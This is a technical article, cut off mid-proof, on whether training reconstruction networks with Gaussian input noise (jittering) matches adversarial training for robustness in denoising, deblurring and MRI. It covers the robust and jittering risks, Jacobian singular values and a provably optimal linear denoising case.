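# Training with Gaussian noise as a defence against worst-case input perturbations

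## Worst-case error, random error and the two ways to train against them

Jittering is a way of training machine-learning models that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the inputs at every training step and leaves the target outputs unchanged. The noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. No noise is added at prediction time. The method dates from at least the early 1990s, and its main use has been to keep neural networks from overfitting. Researchers have also tried it as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the output as wrong as possible. The standard defence, adversarial training, searches for such changes during training and fits the model to them, which takes a lot of computation. Jittering adds almost no computation, so it would be a convenient alternative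 if it protected models equally well.

Noise chosen by an adversary can degrade image denoising much more than random noise, even when the total noise energy is no higher. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, trained DnCNN, a standard convolutional denoiser, on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to a standard deviation of 25 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They tested it on the grey-scale benchmark Set12. With random noise at level 15, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of closeness to the clean image, where higher is better) was 32.78 dB. In a second test, they reduced the random noise to level 8 and let an adversary add a perturbation of at most level 7, so that the total noise energy could not exceed that of the first test. The PSNR fell to 26.25 dB, which means about four and a half times the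 squared error. In one example, noise remained on a roof and strange contours appeared in the sky. The adversary was also fairly weak, because it had only five search steps and its perturbation had to average to zero over the image, so it could gain nothing by brightening the picture.

A shift in the overall noise level does not seem to explain the damage that adversarial perturbations do to image denoisers. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) reports that the denoisers had no trouble with Gaussian noise at the same level as the adversarial noise, while the adversarial noise, which looks the same to the eye, left serious artefacts and altered the texture.

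### Reconstruction compared with classification

Denoising is the simplest example of an inverse problem, the task of recovering a signal x from a measurement

y = Ax + z,

where A is a known matrix, the forward operator, and z is random noise. Three cases recur:

- In denoising, A is the identity, so the measurement is the image plus noise.
- In deblurring, A replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours.
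- In accelerated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the scanner measures spatial frequencies of the image and skips many of them to save time. A is then a Fourier transform followed by deletion of the skipped frequencies.

An estimator f, which may be a matrix or a neural network, maps the measurement y to a reconstruction f(y). The signal energy σ_c² is the expected value of ‖x‖², and the measurement-noise energy σ_z² is the expected value of ‖z‖². The noise has variance σ_z²/m in each of the m measured coordinates.

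Deliberately chosen perturbations can also do harm in MRI. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, searched for tiny changes to the scanner data that would make pretrained networks draw a white line absent from the original reconstruction. For brain images and a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, the average similarity between the clean and perturbed inputs was 61.72 dB, but between the two reconstructions it was only 26.00 dB. They also note that there is no consensus in the literature on whether networks are more fragile than classical algorithms in this setting.

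Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns classifiers, and its lessons don't transfer well to reconstruction. A classifier outputs one of a finite set of labels, so a perturbation changes the output only if it pushes the input across a decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. The natural measure of robustness is therefore the distance to that boundary. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) point out that reconstruction has no such boundary. Its error is a matter of degree, and nearly every perturbation changes the output a little, so the natural measure is the size of that change.

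In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) took this difference as a reason to doubt that reconstruction networks must be as fragile as classifiers. They added that provably robust algorithms exist for many inverse problems and often serve as templates for the networks. That is a reasonable prior, but it doesn't bound a network's sensitivity to perturbations, because a map without jumps can still be very steep.

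### Three risks

Comparing random and chosen noise requires three different averages of the squared error. All norms are ℓ2 norms (Euclidean lengths).

- Standard risk: R_0(f) = E ‖f(y) − x‖²
- Robust risk: R_ε(f) = E [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + e) − x‖² ]
- Jittering risk: J_σ_w(f) = E ‖f(y + w) − x‖², with w drawn from N(0, σ_w² I)

The expectation is over signals and measurement noise, and in the jittering risk also over w. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum length of the adversary's perturbation e. The jittering level σ_w is the standard deviation of the added noise in each coordinate. Setting ε or σ_w to zero gives the standard risk.

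In the robust risk, the maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary picks a new e for every measurement, knowing both the signal x and the actual noise z. Suppose a reconstruction's error is a vector of length 3, for a squared error of 9, and the budget lets the adversary shift the output by 1 in any direction. An adversary who knows the error can shift the output further along it, which raises the squared error to 4² = 16. If the adversary had to use one perturbation for all images, it couldn't be matched to each error, and the average squared error would rise only to 9 + 1 = 10 when the existing errors point in all directions equally often.

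Distributionally robust training takes the maximum outside the average. The adversary chooses one probability distribution of the data from a prescribed set, and the trainer minimises the average error under the worst such distribution. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) develops a version for inverse problems that can confine the uncertainty to the measurement process. When confined in this way, the training defends against a wrong noise model rather than the worst perturbation for each image.

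### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed robust training of classifiers as an inner maximisation over perturbations nested inside an outer minimisation over the model's parameters. The inner maximum has no formula for a neural network, so the usual approach is to approximate it with projected gradient ascent. Krainovic and colleagues use the following version for reconstruction, with N ascent steps.

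1. Start with e = 0.
2. Hold the model fixed and compute the gradient of ‖f(y + e) − x‖² with respect to e. This is the direction in which the error rises fastest.
3. Move e a distance of 2.5 ε/N in that direction. The steps add up to two and a half times the budget, enough to reach the edge of the allowed ball and then travel along it.
4. If e is now longer than ε, scale it back to length ε. This is the projection.
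5. Repeat from step 2 until N steps are done.

Adversarial training runs this search inside an ordinary training loop. For each batch, the trainer runs the search against the current model, computes the error of f(y + e) against the clean signal x, and takes one descent step on the parameters. This step changes the model slightly and makes the old perturbations out of date, so the next batch needs a new search.

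The search can stop at a local maximum because a network's error is not a concave function of e. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is encouraging, but the result is for classifiers and does not rule out larger errors at maxima that gradients do not lead to. Genzel and colleagues ran several random starts for each signal and kept the worst result. Even with restarts, the measured robust risk of a network is a lower bound on its true robust risk.

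Adversarial training takes more computation as the number of ascent steps grows, because each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), N steps multiply the computation per batch by N + 1 compared with standard training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a more detailed count for one common form of adversarial training. With ten steps, each iteration takes as much computation as about 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for standard training. The ratio is about nine rather than eleven because computing the gradient with respect to the image alone takes less work than a full backward pass. In the denoising experiments of Krainovic and colleagues, adversarial training with three ascent steps took 9.7 GPU hours, and standard training took 3.0.

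Some variants of adversarial training need less computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) describes one that takes the gradient for the perturbation from the same backward pass that updates the parameters, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. How much computation jittering saves therefore depends on which form of adversarial training it is compared with.

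### Jittering as a training loop

Jittering has no search in it.

1. Take a batch of pairs (y, x).
2. For each y, draw a new noise vector w from N(0, σ_w² I).
3. Compute ‖f(y + w) − x‖², with x left clean.
4. Take one descent step on the parameters, and go on to the next batch.

Drawing fresh noise matters because a large enough network could memorise a noise vector that was drawn once and kept as part of the data. Krainovic and colleagues measured 3.0 GPU hours for a jittering run, the same as for standard training. That figure excludes choosing σ_w. They trained networks on a grid of noise levels and picked the best one for each perturbation budget ε on validation data, so the total is several runs unless σ_w can be set from theory. However, the same grid of trained networks serves every budget, while adversarial training needs a new run for each ε.

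When the measurement noise is Gaussian, jittering is standard training for a noisier instrument than the real one. The training input is y + w = Ax + (z + w), and z + w is also Gaussian, with variance σ_z²/m + σ_w² per coordinate. Genzel and colleagues use "jittering" slightly differently. They begin with noiseless measurements and redraw the measurement noise itself in every epoch, at randomly varying strength.

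### Singular values, gains and the Jacobian

Whether preparing for a noisier instrument also prepares a model for an adversary depends on how the forward operator treats different directions. Two dimensions are enough to introduce the terms. Take a signal (x₁, x₂) and a forward operator that passes the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second to a fifth:

y₁ = x₁ + z₁, y₂ = 0.2 x₂ + z₂.

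The factors s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.2 are the singular values of A. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular directions in signal space to perpendicular directions in measurement space and scales each by its own singular value s_i. In denoising, all the singular values are 1. A blur has small singular values for fine detail, and accelerated MRI has singular values of zero for the frequencies the scanner skips.

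A linear estimator that works along the same axes multiplies y₁ by a gain g₁ and y₂ by a gain g₂. The gains that undo A exactly are 1/s_i, here 1 and 5. A perturbation of length 0.1 then moves the reconstruction by 0.1 if it lies along the first axis and by 0.5 if it lies along the second. An adversary who wants the largest shift picks the second axis, for a squared shift of 0.25. Random noise with the same average squared length, 0.01, splits it equally between the two axes, so the average squared shift is 0.005 × (1² + 5²) = 0.13.

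Lowering g₂ to 2 cuts the largest shift from 0.5 to 0.2, but the estimator then returns 0.4 x₂ instead of x₂, even without noise. Training a linear estimator means choosing a point on this trade-off for every direction, and minimizing each of the three risks can lead to different choices.

The gains of a neural network f depend on its input y. For a small perturbation e, f(y + e) ≈ f(y) + J(y)e, where the Jacobian J(y) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The singular values of J(y) therefore act as gains near y. The linear estimator above has the same Jacobian everywhere, with 1 and 5 on its diagonal.

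If the estimator instead outputs zero for the second coordinate when |y₂| is below 0.1, and five times the excess over 0.1 otherwise, the second diagonal entry of the Jacobian is 0 for small measurements and 5 for larger ones. At y₂ = 0.05 this entry is 0, yet a perturbation of 0.1 raises y₂ to 0.15 and changes the output by 0.25. The Jacobian describes the estimator only near the point where it is evaluated, and a realistic perturbation budget may reach beyond that neighbourhood.

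### The question in exact form

For each jittering level σ_w, let f_σ_w be the estimator that minimises the jittering risk at that level. Fix a perturbation budget ε. Is there some σ_w for which f_σ_w also minimises the robust risk R_ε? If there is none, the price of using jittering is the gap

min over σ_w of R_ε(f_σ_w) − min over f of R_ε(f),

which is never negative. The level may depend on ε, σ_c² and σ_z². Nothing requires the two risks to have equal values; they only need a common minimiser. Jittering has a single adjustable number, so the estimators it can produce form a one-parameter curve among all possible estimators, and the question is whether that curve passes through the robust optimum or how close it comes. For one linear denoising problem it provably does pass through.

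Robustness to random noise differs from robustness to worst-case perturbations. *SGD Jittering* (2024) defines an "average-case robustness risk", in which the perturbation is random and Gaussian, and proves that, in denoising, a variant of jittering for iterative reconstruction networks does at least as well on this risk as standard training. This is roughly what one would expect, since training with noise minimises nearly the same quantity, but the proof does not address the maximum over e. The denoiser of Yan and colleagues handled random noise well but still lost 6.5 dB under adversarial perturbation. Its training inputs contained the noise it had to remove but no additional noise.

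Generalisation, meaning low standard risk on data outside the training set, is also separate from worst-case robustness. With few training examples, jittering can improve generalisation by reducing overfitting. With unlimited data there is no overfitting to reduce, and the minimiser of the standard risk is by definition the best possible on clean inputs. Jittering can then only leave the standard risk unchanged or raise it, though it may still lower the robust risk. In practice, generalisation and robustness sometimes improve together. Yan and colleagues trained a denoiser on a mixture of Gaussian and adversarial noise and tested it on SIDD, a set of photographs with real camera noise. It reached 33.44 dB, against 27.20 dB for the same network with standard training.

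## What added noise penalises, and what an adversary exploits

For most models, the estimator that minimises the robust risk has no known closed form, so we can't compare it directly with the noise-trained estimator. Taylor expansions allow an indirect comparison by identifying the property of a model that raises its error under small random noise and the property that an adversary exploits. Both depend on the singular values of the Jacobian, but in different ways.

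### The penalty that noise adds to the error

Fix a measurement y and its signal x, and write r = f(y) − x for the error without added noise. For small w,

f(y + w) ≈ f(y) + Jw + ½ q(w),

where J is the Jacobian at y and q(w) collects the second-order effects. Its k-th entry is wᵀH_k w, with H_k the matrix of second derivatives of output k. The squared error is then the squared length of r + Jw + ½ q(w). Averaging over w and keeping terms up to σ_w² gives four contributions:

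- ‖r‖² stays as it is.
- The cross term 2 r·Jw averages to zero, because w is as likely to point one way as the opposite way.
- ‖Jw‖² averages to σ_w²‖J‖_F². The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J, and ‖J‖_F² also equals the sum of the squared singular values.
- r·q(w) averages to σ_w² r·Δf(y), where the Laplacian Δf adds up the second derivatives of each output along all input coordinates.

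Together,

E‖f(y + w) − x‖² ≈ ‖f(y) − x‖² + σ_w²‖J(y)‖_F² + σ_w² (f(y) − x)·Δf(y).

The last term, which depends on curvature, can be positive or negative. For example, if f(y) = y² in one dimension, with y = 1 and a target of 2, the error is −1, the squared slope is 4 and the second derivative is 2. The curvature term is therefore −2σ_w², and the expansion gives 1 + (4 − 2)σ_w². The exact average is 1 + 2σ_w² + 3σ_w⁴. The extra 3σ_w⁴ is negligible at σ_w = 0.1, but at σ_w = 1 it is larger than the second-order correction of 2σ_w².

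A linear estimator f(y) = Hy has no second derivatives, so the formula is exact at any noise level, and the jittering risk equals the standard risk plus σ_w²‖H‖_F². For the estimator with gains of 1 and 5 in the previous section, the penalty is 26σ_w², and the second axis contributes 25σ_w² of it.

### Bishop's argument for dropping the curvature term

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, argued that when the noise is small, the curvature term does not affect which model is best. Removing it leaves the squared error plus a multiple of ‖J‖_F². This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises a function's squared derivatives to favour smoother functions. Bishop wanted to remove the term because the full penalty has no lower bound. A network could keep reducing the penalty by bending sharply wherever its output is wrong, so it is no use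 as a training objective on its own.

His argument has four steps:

1. Without added noise, the squared error is smallest when f(y) equals m(y), the average of all the signals x that could have produced y.
2. A penalty of order σ_w² moves the best f away from m by an amount of order σ_w².
3. Averaging the curvature term over the possible signals x replaces f(y) − x by f(y) − m(y), which is of order σ_w² at the optimum.
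4. The term already carries a factor σ_w², so at the optimum it is of order σ_w⁴, and the expansion ignores terms of that order anyway.

The argument assumes small noise, a very large data set and a network flexible enough to get close to m. The individual errors f(y) − x don't have to be small, which matters for denoising because the measurement leaves x uncertain however good the estimator is.

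Step 4 has a gap, though. The location of a minimum depends on how the error changes when f changes, and a term can be zero at some f while its rate of change there is not. Suppose, in one dimension, that the target is always y² and the inputs are spread evenly over a long interval. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) pointed out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that jittering amounts to fitting the convolution of the target with the noise density, which is a local weighted average of the target. Away from the ends of the interval, that average is y² + σ_w². Minimising the squared error plus σ_w² times the squared slope gives y² + 2σ_w² instead. Both procedures raise the parabola, but the explicit penalty raises it twice as much. So for non-linear models, the Tikhonov form gets the direction of the effect right but can get its size wrong.

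The reduction is safer when many different functions fit the training data exactly. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, rederive the penalty under this assumption. If f(y) = x at every training point, the curvature term is zero for all such functions, and for small noise the Jacobian penalty decides between them. (Both papers print the curvature term with half its proper weight, which makes no difference once it is gone.)

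### Noise in hidden layers and noise that is not small

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, work out the penalty when the trainer adds Gaussian noise to the activations of the hidden layers as well as to the inputs. For squared error it becomes a sum over layers,

Σ_k σ_k²‖J_k‖_F²,

where σ_k is the noise level at layer k and J_k is the Jacobian of the output with respect to that layer's activations. Ordinary jittering is the k = 0 term. The penalty is larger for functions with a lot of high-frequency content, which is another way of saying that it favours smooth ones.

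They also checked how much the formula leaves out. In six-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer, the penalty was larger than the remainder at initialisation, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. To test the rest of training, they trained some networks on photographs of house numbers with noise of variance 0.1 and others with the explicit penalty. The two groups had similar test losses throughout.

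Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability they give to the correct class. With this loss, Camuto and colleagues find that small noise penalises the slopes of each class's score with a weight of roughly p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the class. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so small noise does little to flatten a classifier where it is already confident.

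Strong noise is harder to analyse, but Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, manage it for the random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights F. Only the output weights v are trainable. The trainer makes ℓ noisy copies of each input. As ℓ grows, fitting all the copies becomes equivalent to fitting the clean inputs with a modified activation function and an extra penalty vᵀRv, where

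R = μ₁² FᵀF + μ₃² I.

The constants μ₁ and μ₃ depend on the activation function and the noise level. This is a weighted version of ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights. The FᵀF term measures how strongly noise passes through the roughly linear part of the network, and the rest accounts for the network's non-linear response. In simulations with noise as strong as the inputs, 180 copies were enough for the two procedures to agree closely. The result assumes Gaussian inputs and very large dimensions, and it rests on a conjecture that Dhifallah and Lu support with simulations but do not prove.

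### All the singular values, or only the largest

Write g_i for the gains near y, the singular values of the Jacobian, and g_max for the largest. Small noise adds σ_w² Σ g_i² to the squared error, leaving the curvature term aside. An adversary with a small budget chooses e to maximise ‖r + Je‖², and the result lies between two bounds:

‖r‖² + ε² g_max² ≤ max ‖r + Je‖² ≤ (‖r‖ + ε g_max)².

The adversary can reach at least the lower bound by putting the whole budget on the input direction with the largest gain and picking the sign that doesn't reduce the existing error. It can reach the upper bound when the existing error points along the corresponding output direction. The other gains affect where the maximum falls between the bounds but can't move it outside them. With gains of 1 and 5, an existing error of length 1 and a budget of 0.1, the worst squared error is between 1.25 and 2.25. Random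 noise with the same average energy raises the squared error to only 1.13 on average.

The two quantities agree when all the non-zero gains are equal. Consider a projection that keeps d of n dimensions and discards the rest. It has d gains of 1 and n − d gains of 0. A random perturbation of length ε puts on average only a share d/n of its squared length into the directions that survive, so the output changes by ε²d/n on average in squared norm. The adversary puts everything into those directions and gets ε². For d = 100 and n = 3,072, that is about 31 times as much. The trainer can make up the difference with stronger noise, because with d equal gains Σ g_i² is always d g_max², and reducing one reduces the other in proportion. Setting σ_w = ε/√d makes the average squared shift equal to the worst one. (The level that is optimal for denoising also depends on the signal and noise energies, as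 the next section explains.)

When the gains are unequal, no single σ_w does this for all models. Consider two models that take 3,072 numbers as input and fit the data equally well. The first has a hundred gains of 1, so Σ g_i² = 100, and the second has a single gain of 9, so Σ g_i² = 81. Jittering at any level favours the second model, even though an adversary can shift its output by 81 times as much in squared norm as the first model's.

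This example somewhat understates the benefit of jittering, because real models can usually adjust their gains one by one. The derivative of g_i² is 2g_i, so the pressure to shrink a gain is proportional to its size, and is nine times as strong for a gain of 9 as for a gain of 1. Jittering therefore shrinks most strongly the gains an adversary would use. But it also shrinks many small gains that an adversary would ignore, which reduces accuracy without adding protection.

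Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that a version of adversarial training targets g_max directly. Their theorem assumes a piecewise-linear network, an ℓ2 budget small enough to stay inside one linear piece, and a search that maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs. Under these conditions, each search step multiplies a vector by J and then by Jᵀ. Repeating this step is the power method, a standard way to find the direction with the largest singular value.

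Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fit this account. Adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the directions in which the network's last hidden layer had its largest gains. A direct penalty on the largest gain gave classifiers as robust as adversarially trained ones. The researchers expect a Frobenius penalty to do less well because it controls the largest gain only indirectly, though they base this on the algebra, not an experiment.

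A trainer could try to fix the mismatch by changing the shape of the noise. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ instead of σ_w²I, the leading penalty becomes the trace of JΣJᵀ, which weights each direction by the noise variance along it. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) uses this idea for decoding speech from brain recordings, and derives a penalty that is strongest along the directions in which recording artefacts vary most. It drops the curvature term, assuming that the decoder is nearly linear along those directions or already fits well. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) derives a related penalty, with weights that depend on pixel magnitudes, for impulse noise, which wipes out individual pixels at random.

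Artefacts have roughly the same directions from one recording to the next, but the direction an adversary exploits changes with every input and every parameter update. Shaping noise to follow that direction would require the same search as adversarial training.

Shaping the noise to the data can work against robustness. Jacobsen and colleagues make the common assumption that realistic inputs lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the input space, so isotropic noise is almost perpendicular to the surface. They project the noise onto the surface's tangent directions, which improves generalisation in their tests on strongly curved surfaces in three dimensions. The resulting penalty covers only the tangential part of the gradient. An adversary who may leave the surface can therefore use the perpendicular part, which this noise does not limit.

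### Noise strong enough to match the adversary lands far from the data

A model with a single output has only one non-zero gain, so the sum and the maximum coincide, but noise and an adversary can still change the output by different amounts. For a linear score a·y with weight vector a, an adversary can change the score by ε‖a‖, while noise changes it by a random amount with standard deviation σ_w‖a‖. For the noise to have as large an effect as the adversary, σ_w has to be about as large as ε.

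σ_w is the noise level per coordinate, so the length of the whole noise vector is close to σ_w√n. For an image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, n = 3,072 and √n is about 55, so the noise vector is about 55 times as long as the adversarial perturbation it replaces. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.5, the matching noise has a length of about 28, half the length of a completely white image. The trainer could instead choose noise as long as the budget, but that noise would shift the score only about 1/55 as much as the adversary does.

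In a linear model the extra length does no harm. The noise component along a, which has typical size σ_w, changes the score, and the 3,071 perpendicular components do not. In a non-linear network the perpendicular components switch hidden units on and off, so the Jacobian at y + w can be quite unlike the Jacobian at y. The expansion around y may then be a poor description of what training does.

The length of the noise also hardly varies. At σ_w = 0.5 it is 27.7, give or take about 0.35, so the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. The adversary moves inside a ball of radius 0.5 centred on the image, where almost none of those copies land. Unless noisy copies of other images land there, the network could be very steep inside the ball without raising the training loss. Whether it is steep depends on how the network interpolates between its training points, which the loss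 doesn't determine.

The best argument on the other side comes from the convolution result, which holds for noise of any strength when the inputs are evenly spread. If a target stays between −B and B, its convolution with Gaussian noise has a slope of at most about 0.8 B/σ_w in every direction and at every point, including the centre of the shell. A network that learned this local average would be robust to perturbations much shorter than σ_w. But the average is hard to learn. Reed and colleagues warned that jittering needs many more sample presentations to average over the noise, and a network with 3,072 inputs sees only a tiny fraction of the possible noise vectors around each image. Real inputs also violate the result's assumption that inputs are evenly spread.

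How serious the distance problem is depends on the number of substantial gains. In general, matching the average squared shift to the worst one requires

σ_w√n / ε = √( n g_max² / Σ g_i² ).

With d equal non-zero gains, the right-hand side is √(n/d). For an estimator that passes all n directions equally, it is 1, so the noise's length does not exceed the budget. A classifier with ten outputs has at most ten non-zero gains, so for an image of 3,072 numbers the right-hand side is at least 17.5. Distance should therefore cause more trouble for classifiers than for denoisers that preserve many directions.

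### Does a smoother model have to be more robust?

People often justify jittering as a defence by saying that noise smooths the model and that a smooth model is robust. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) contains a compact version of this reasoning. It goes from the noise loss to the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and from there to "ultimately the Lipschitz constant", the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Spelled out for robust risk, the inference needs four claims:

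1. Jittering lowers ‖J‖_F at the training inputs.
2. A lower ‖J‖_F means a lower g_max.
3. A low g_max at y means that no perturbation within the budget changes the output much.
4. If the output changes little, the robust risk is low.

There is good evidence that jittering lowers the Frobenius norm. For linear models, this reduction follows from the exact formula. For networks, *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares models trained with and without Gaussian noise on their inputs to predict how a scene will change after an action. In every task, two estimates of ‖J‖_F² were lower for the noise-trained model. The paper notes that this result holds only near the inputs evaluated and does not guarantee global robustness.

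The step from ‖J‖_F to g_max is much weaker. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* relies on the fact that each norm bounds the other up to a factor that depends on the dimension. The largest gain can't exceed ‖J‖_F, so reducing ‖J‖_F to a small enough value would be sufficient. But the Frobenius norm of an n × n Jacobian can be anywhere from 1 to √n times its largest gain, so a smaller reduction may not lower g_max. With n = 3,072, for example, a model could go from ‖J‖_F = 55 and g_max = 1 to ‖J‖_F = 5.5 and g_max = 5.5, which would cut its Frobenius norm tenfold but raise its worst-case sensitivity more than fivefold. The pressure on large gains makes such a change unlikely, but the equivalence of norms doesn't rule it out. The Lipschitz constant is even harder to control, because it depends on all inputs and the noise loss only samples around the training data.

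Whether a low g_max at y protects the whole ball around y depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes. Roth and colleagues measured this on their CIFAR-10 classifiers by moving away from test images in random and adversarial directions. In the normally trained network, the largest gain grew around the data points. The adversarially trained networks stayed nearly linear out to about the perturbation budget used in training. This is partly expected, because adversarial training includes points in that region. They did not compare jittering, whose training points lie mostly outside the ball.

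The last claim holds only under a further condition. An estimator that always returns zero has zero gains, but its robust risk is σ_c² at every budget, which is usually far too high. Robust risk includes the error on unperturbed inputs, and smoothing can increase that error. *Noise & pattern* (2025), on detecting defects by reconstructing images, notes that Bishop's penalty pulls the Jacobian towards zero and so conflicts with reproducing the input faithfully. The paper instead penalises ‖J − I‖_F², which favours gains of 1. A model with J = I passes on an adversary's perturbation at full strength but doesn't amplify it.

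For classifiers, Camuto and colleagues offer a more careful version of the inference. They use a first-order lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary:

distance ≥ (score of the true class − score of the runner-up) / (√2 ‖J‖_F).

A smaller Frobenius norm raises this bound if the gap between the scores stays the same. But halving all the scores halves both the gap and the Jacobian without moving any decision boundary, so a smaller norm is not enough by itself. The bound is also first-order, so it assumes that the Jacobian stays nearly constant up to the boundary. In their experiments, networks with noise in every layer had smaller Jacobians than networks with noise only on the inputs, and were less sensitive to noise. This confirms the prediction for random perturbations, where the Frobenius norm is the right measure, but does not show how the same networks would fare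 against an adversary.

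## The denoising problem in which noise training is provably optimal

Training with noise penalises the sum of the squared gains, while an adversary exploits the largest gain. This difference doesn't matter when all the non-zero gains are equal. Krainovic and colleagues studied a linear denoising problem whose best robust estimator has equal gains, and proved that jittering at the right level produces exactly that estimator.

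### A Gaussian signal in a flat subspace

Suppose a signal x has n coordinates but can vary in only d independent directions, like images made by mixing d fixed templates in random proportions. Then x = Uc, where the columns of U are d perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace of possible signals, and c is a Gaussian vector with variance σ_c²/d in each coordinate. The signal energy E‖x‖² is σ_c². When d is large, the length of x hardly varies, so the signals lie close to a sphere inside the subspace.

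The measurement is y = x + z, where the noise z has variance σ_z²/n in each of the n coordinates. Projecting y onto the subspace removes all the noise perpendicular to it and leaves the signal intact. The noise that survives has energy

ν² = σ_z² d/n.

With d = 100 and n = 10,000, one per cent of the noise energy remains, and no linear projection can separate it from the signal.

The estimator is linear, f(y) = Hy. In the July 2023 preprint, Krainovic and colleagues also require H to be symmetric, so it multiplies the input by a gain along each of n perpendicular axes.

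Theorem 1 gives the matrix that minimises the robust risk as d tends to infinity. It is H = αUUᵀ, where UUᵀ is the projection onto the subspace and

α = (σ_c² − εσ_cν / √(σ_c² + ν² − ε²)) / (σ_c² + ν²) if ε < σ_c,

α = 0 if ε ≥ σ_c.

The best robust denoiser projects the measurement onto the subspace and then multiplies it by a single shrinkage factor α. With no adversary, α is σ_c²/(σ_c² + ν²), the classical shrinkage for a noisy Gaussian signal. A larger adversarial budget lowers α, because the estimator also multiplies the adversary's perturbation by α. Once the budget reaches the typical length of the signal, the adversary can cancel the signal, and no estimator does better than always outputting zero.

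Krainovic and colleagues plot α for σ_c = 1 at three noise levels, ν = 0, 0.4 and 1.2. With no adversary, the formula gives 1, 0.86 and 0.41. At all three levels, α is zero for any budget above 1.

### How the proof works

The proof first finds a value below which no symmetric linear estimator can bring the robust risk, and then checks that αUUᵀ reaches it.

**Reduction to the subspace.** An estimator could produce output outside the subspace, but the signal has no component there, so this only adds error. It could also use the part of y outside the subspace, which contains only noise. Call this noise's contribution to the error b, and everything else a. The noise is as likely to have one sign as the other, and the average over both signs is

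½‖a + b‖² + ½‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖².

An estimator that ignores this noise therefore has an error at least as low. Letting the adversary pick a different perturbation for each sign can only raise the average. Confining the adversary to the subspace can only lower the risk, so a lower bound for the confined adversary also holds for the original one. This leaves a problem in d dimensions with noise energy ν².

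**A minimum in place of the maximum.** For a given signal and noise, the adversary's best result is a maximum over all d coordinates of e. Lemma 1 replaces it with a minimum over a single number λ. If v is the error before the attack,

max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of ‖v + He‖² = min over λ ≥ g_max² of [ λε² + vᵀ(I − HHᵀ/λ)⁻¹v ].

The right-hand side replaces the adversary's fixed limit with a penalty of λ per unit of squared length, and adds a constant λε². If λ were below g_max², the adversary could always do better by lengthening the perturbation along the direction with the largest gain, so λ must be at least g_max². The two sides are equal because the error and the single constraint are both quadratic in e, whereas maximising a convex function usually gives only an inequality. In one dimension with gain g, the best λ is g² + |v|g/ε, and the right-hand side becomes (|v| + εg)², as expected.

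**Equalising the gains.** The signal and the noise have the same distribution in every direction of the subspace, so the axes of a symmetric H don't matter and only its gains g_i do. The error along axis i is (g_i − 1)c_i + g_i z_i. It is Gaussian with variance V(g_i)/d, where

V(g) = σ_c²(1 − g)² + ν²g².

V(g) is also the standard risk of an estimator whose d gains all equal g. Substituting these errors into Lemma 1 gives, for each draw of signal and noise,

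min over λ of [ λε² + (1/d) Σ h_i² V(g_i)/(1 − g_i²/λ) ],

where the h_i are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1.

Each fraction is convex in g_i, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing all the gains with their weighted average, with weights proportional to h_i², cannot raise the sum. The weights change from draw to draw, but each direction has the same expected weight, so applying Jensen's inequality again, over the draws, replaces the weighted average with the plain average of the gains. This step works because the fraction is jointly convex in g and λ, so it remains convex in g after minimising over λ.

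**Choosing the common gain.** Call the common gain α. For large d, the average of the h_i² is close to 1, and minimising over λ gives the lower bound

(εα + √(σ_c²(1 − α)² + ν²α²))².

The square root is the typical length of the error without an adversary, and εα is the furthest the adversary can shift the output. The two lengths add because the adversary pushes in the direction of the existing error. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

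σ_c² − (σ_c² + ν²)α = ε√V(α),

and solving for α gives the formula in Theorem 1. If ε ≥ σ_c, the bound rises with α from the start, so the best choice is α = 0.

**Reaching the bound.** For H = αUUᵀ, the worst perturbation has an explicit form. In the coordinates of the subspace, the error before the attack is

r = (α − 1)c + αUᵀz,

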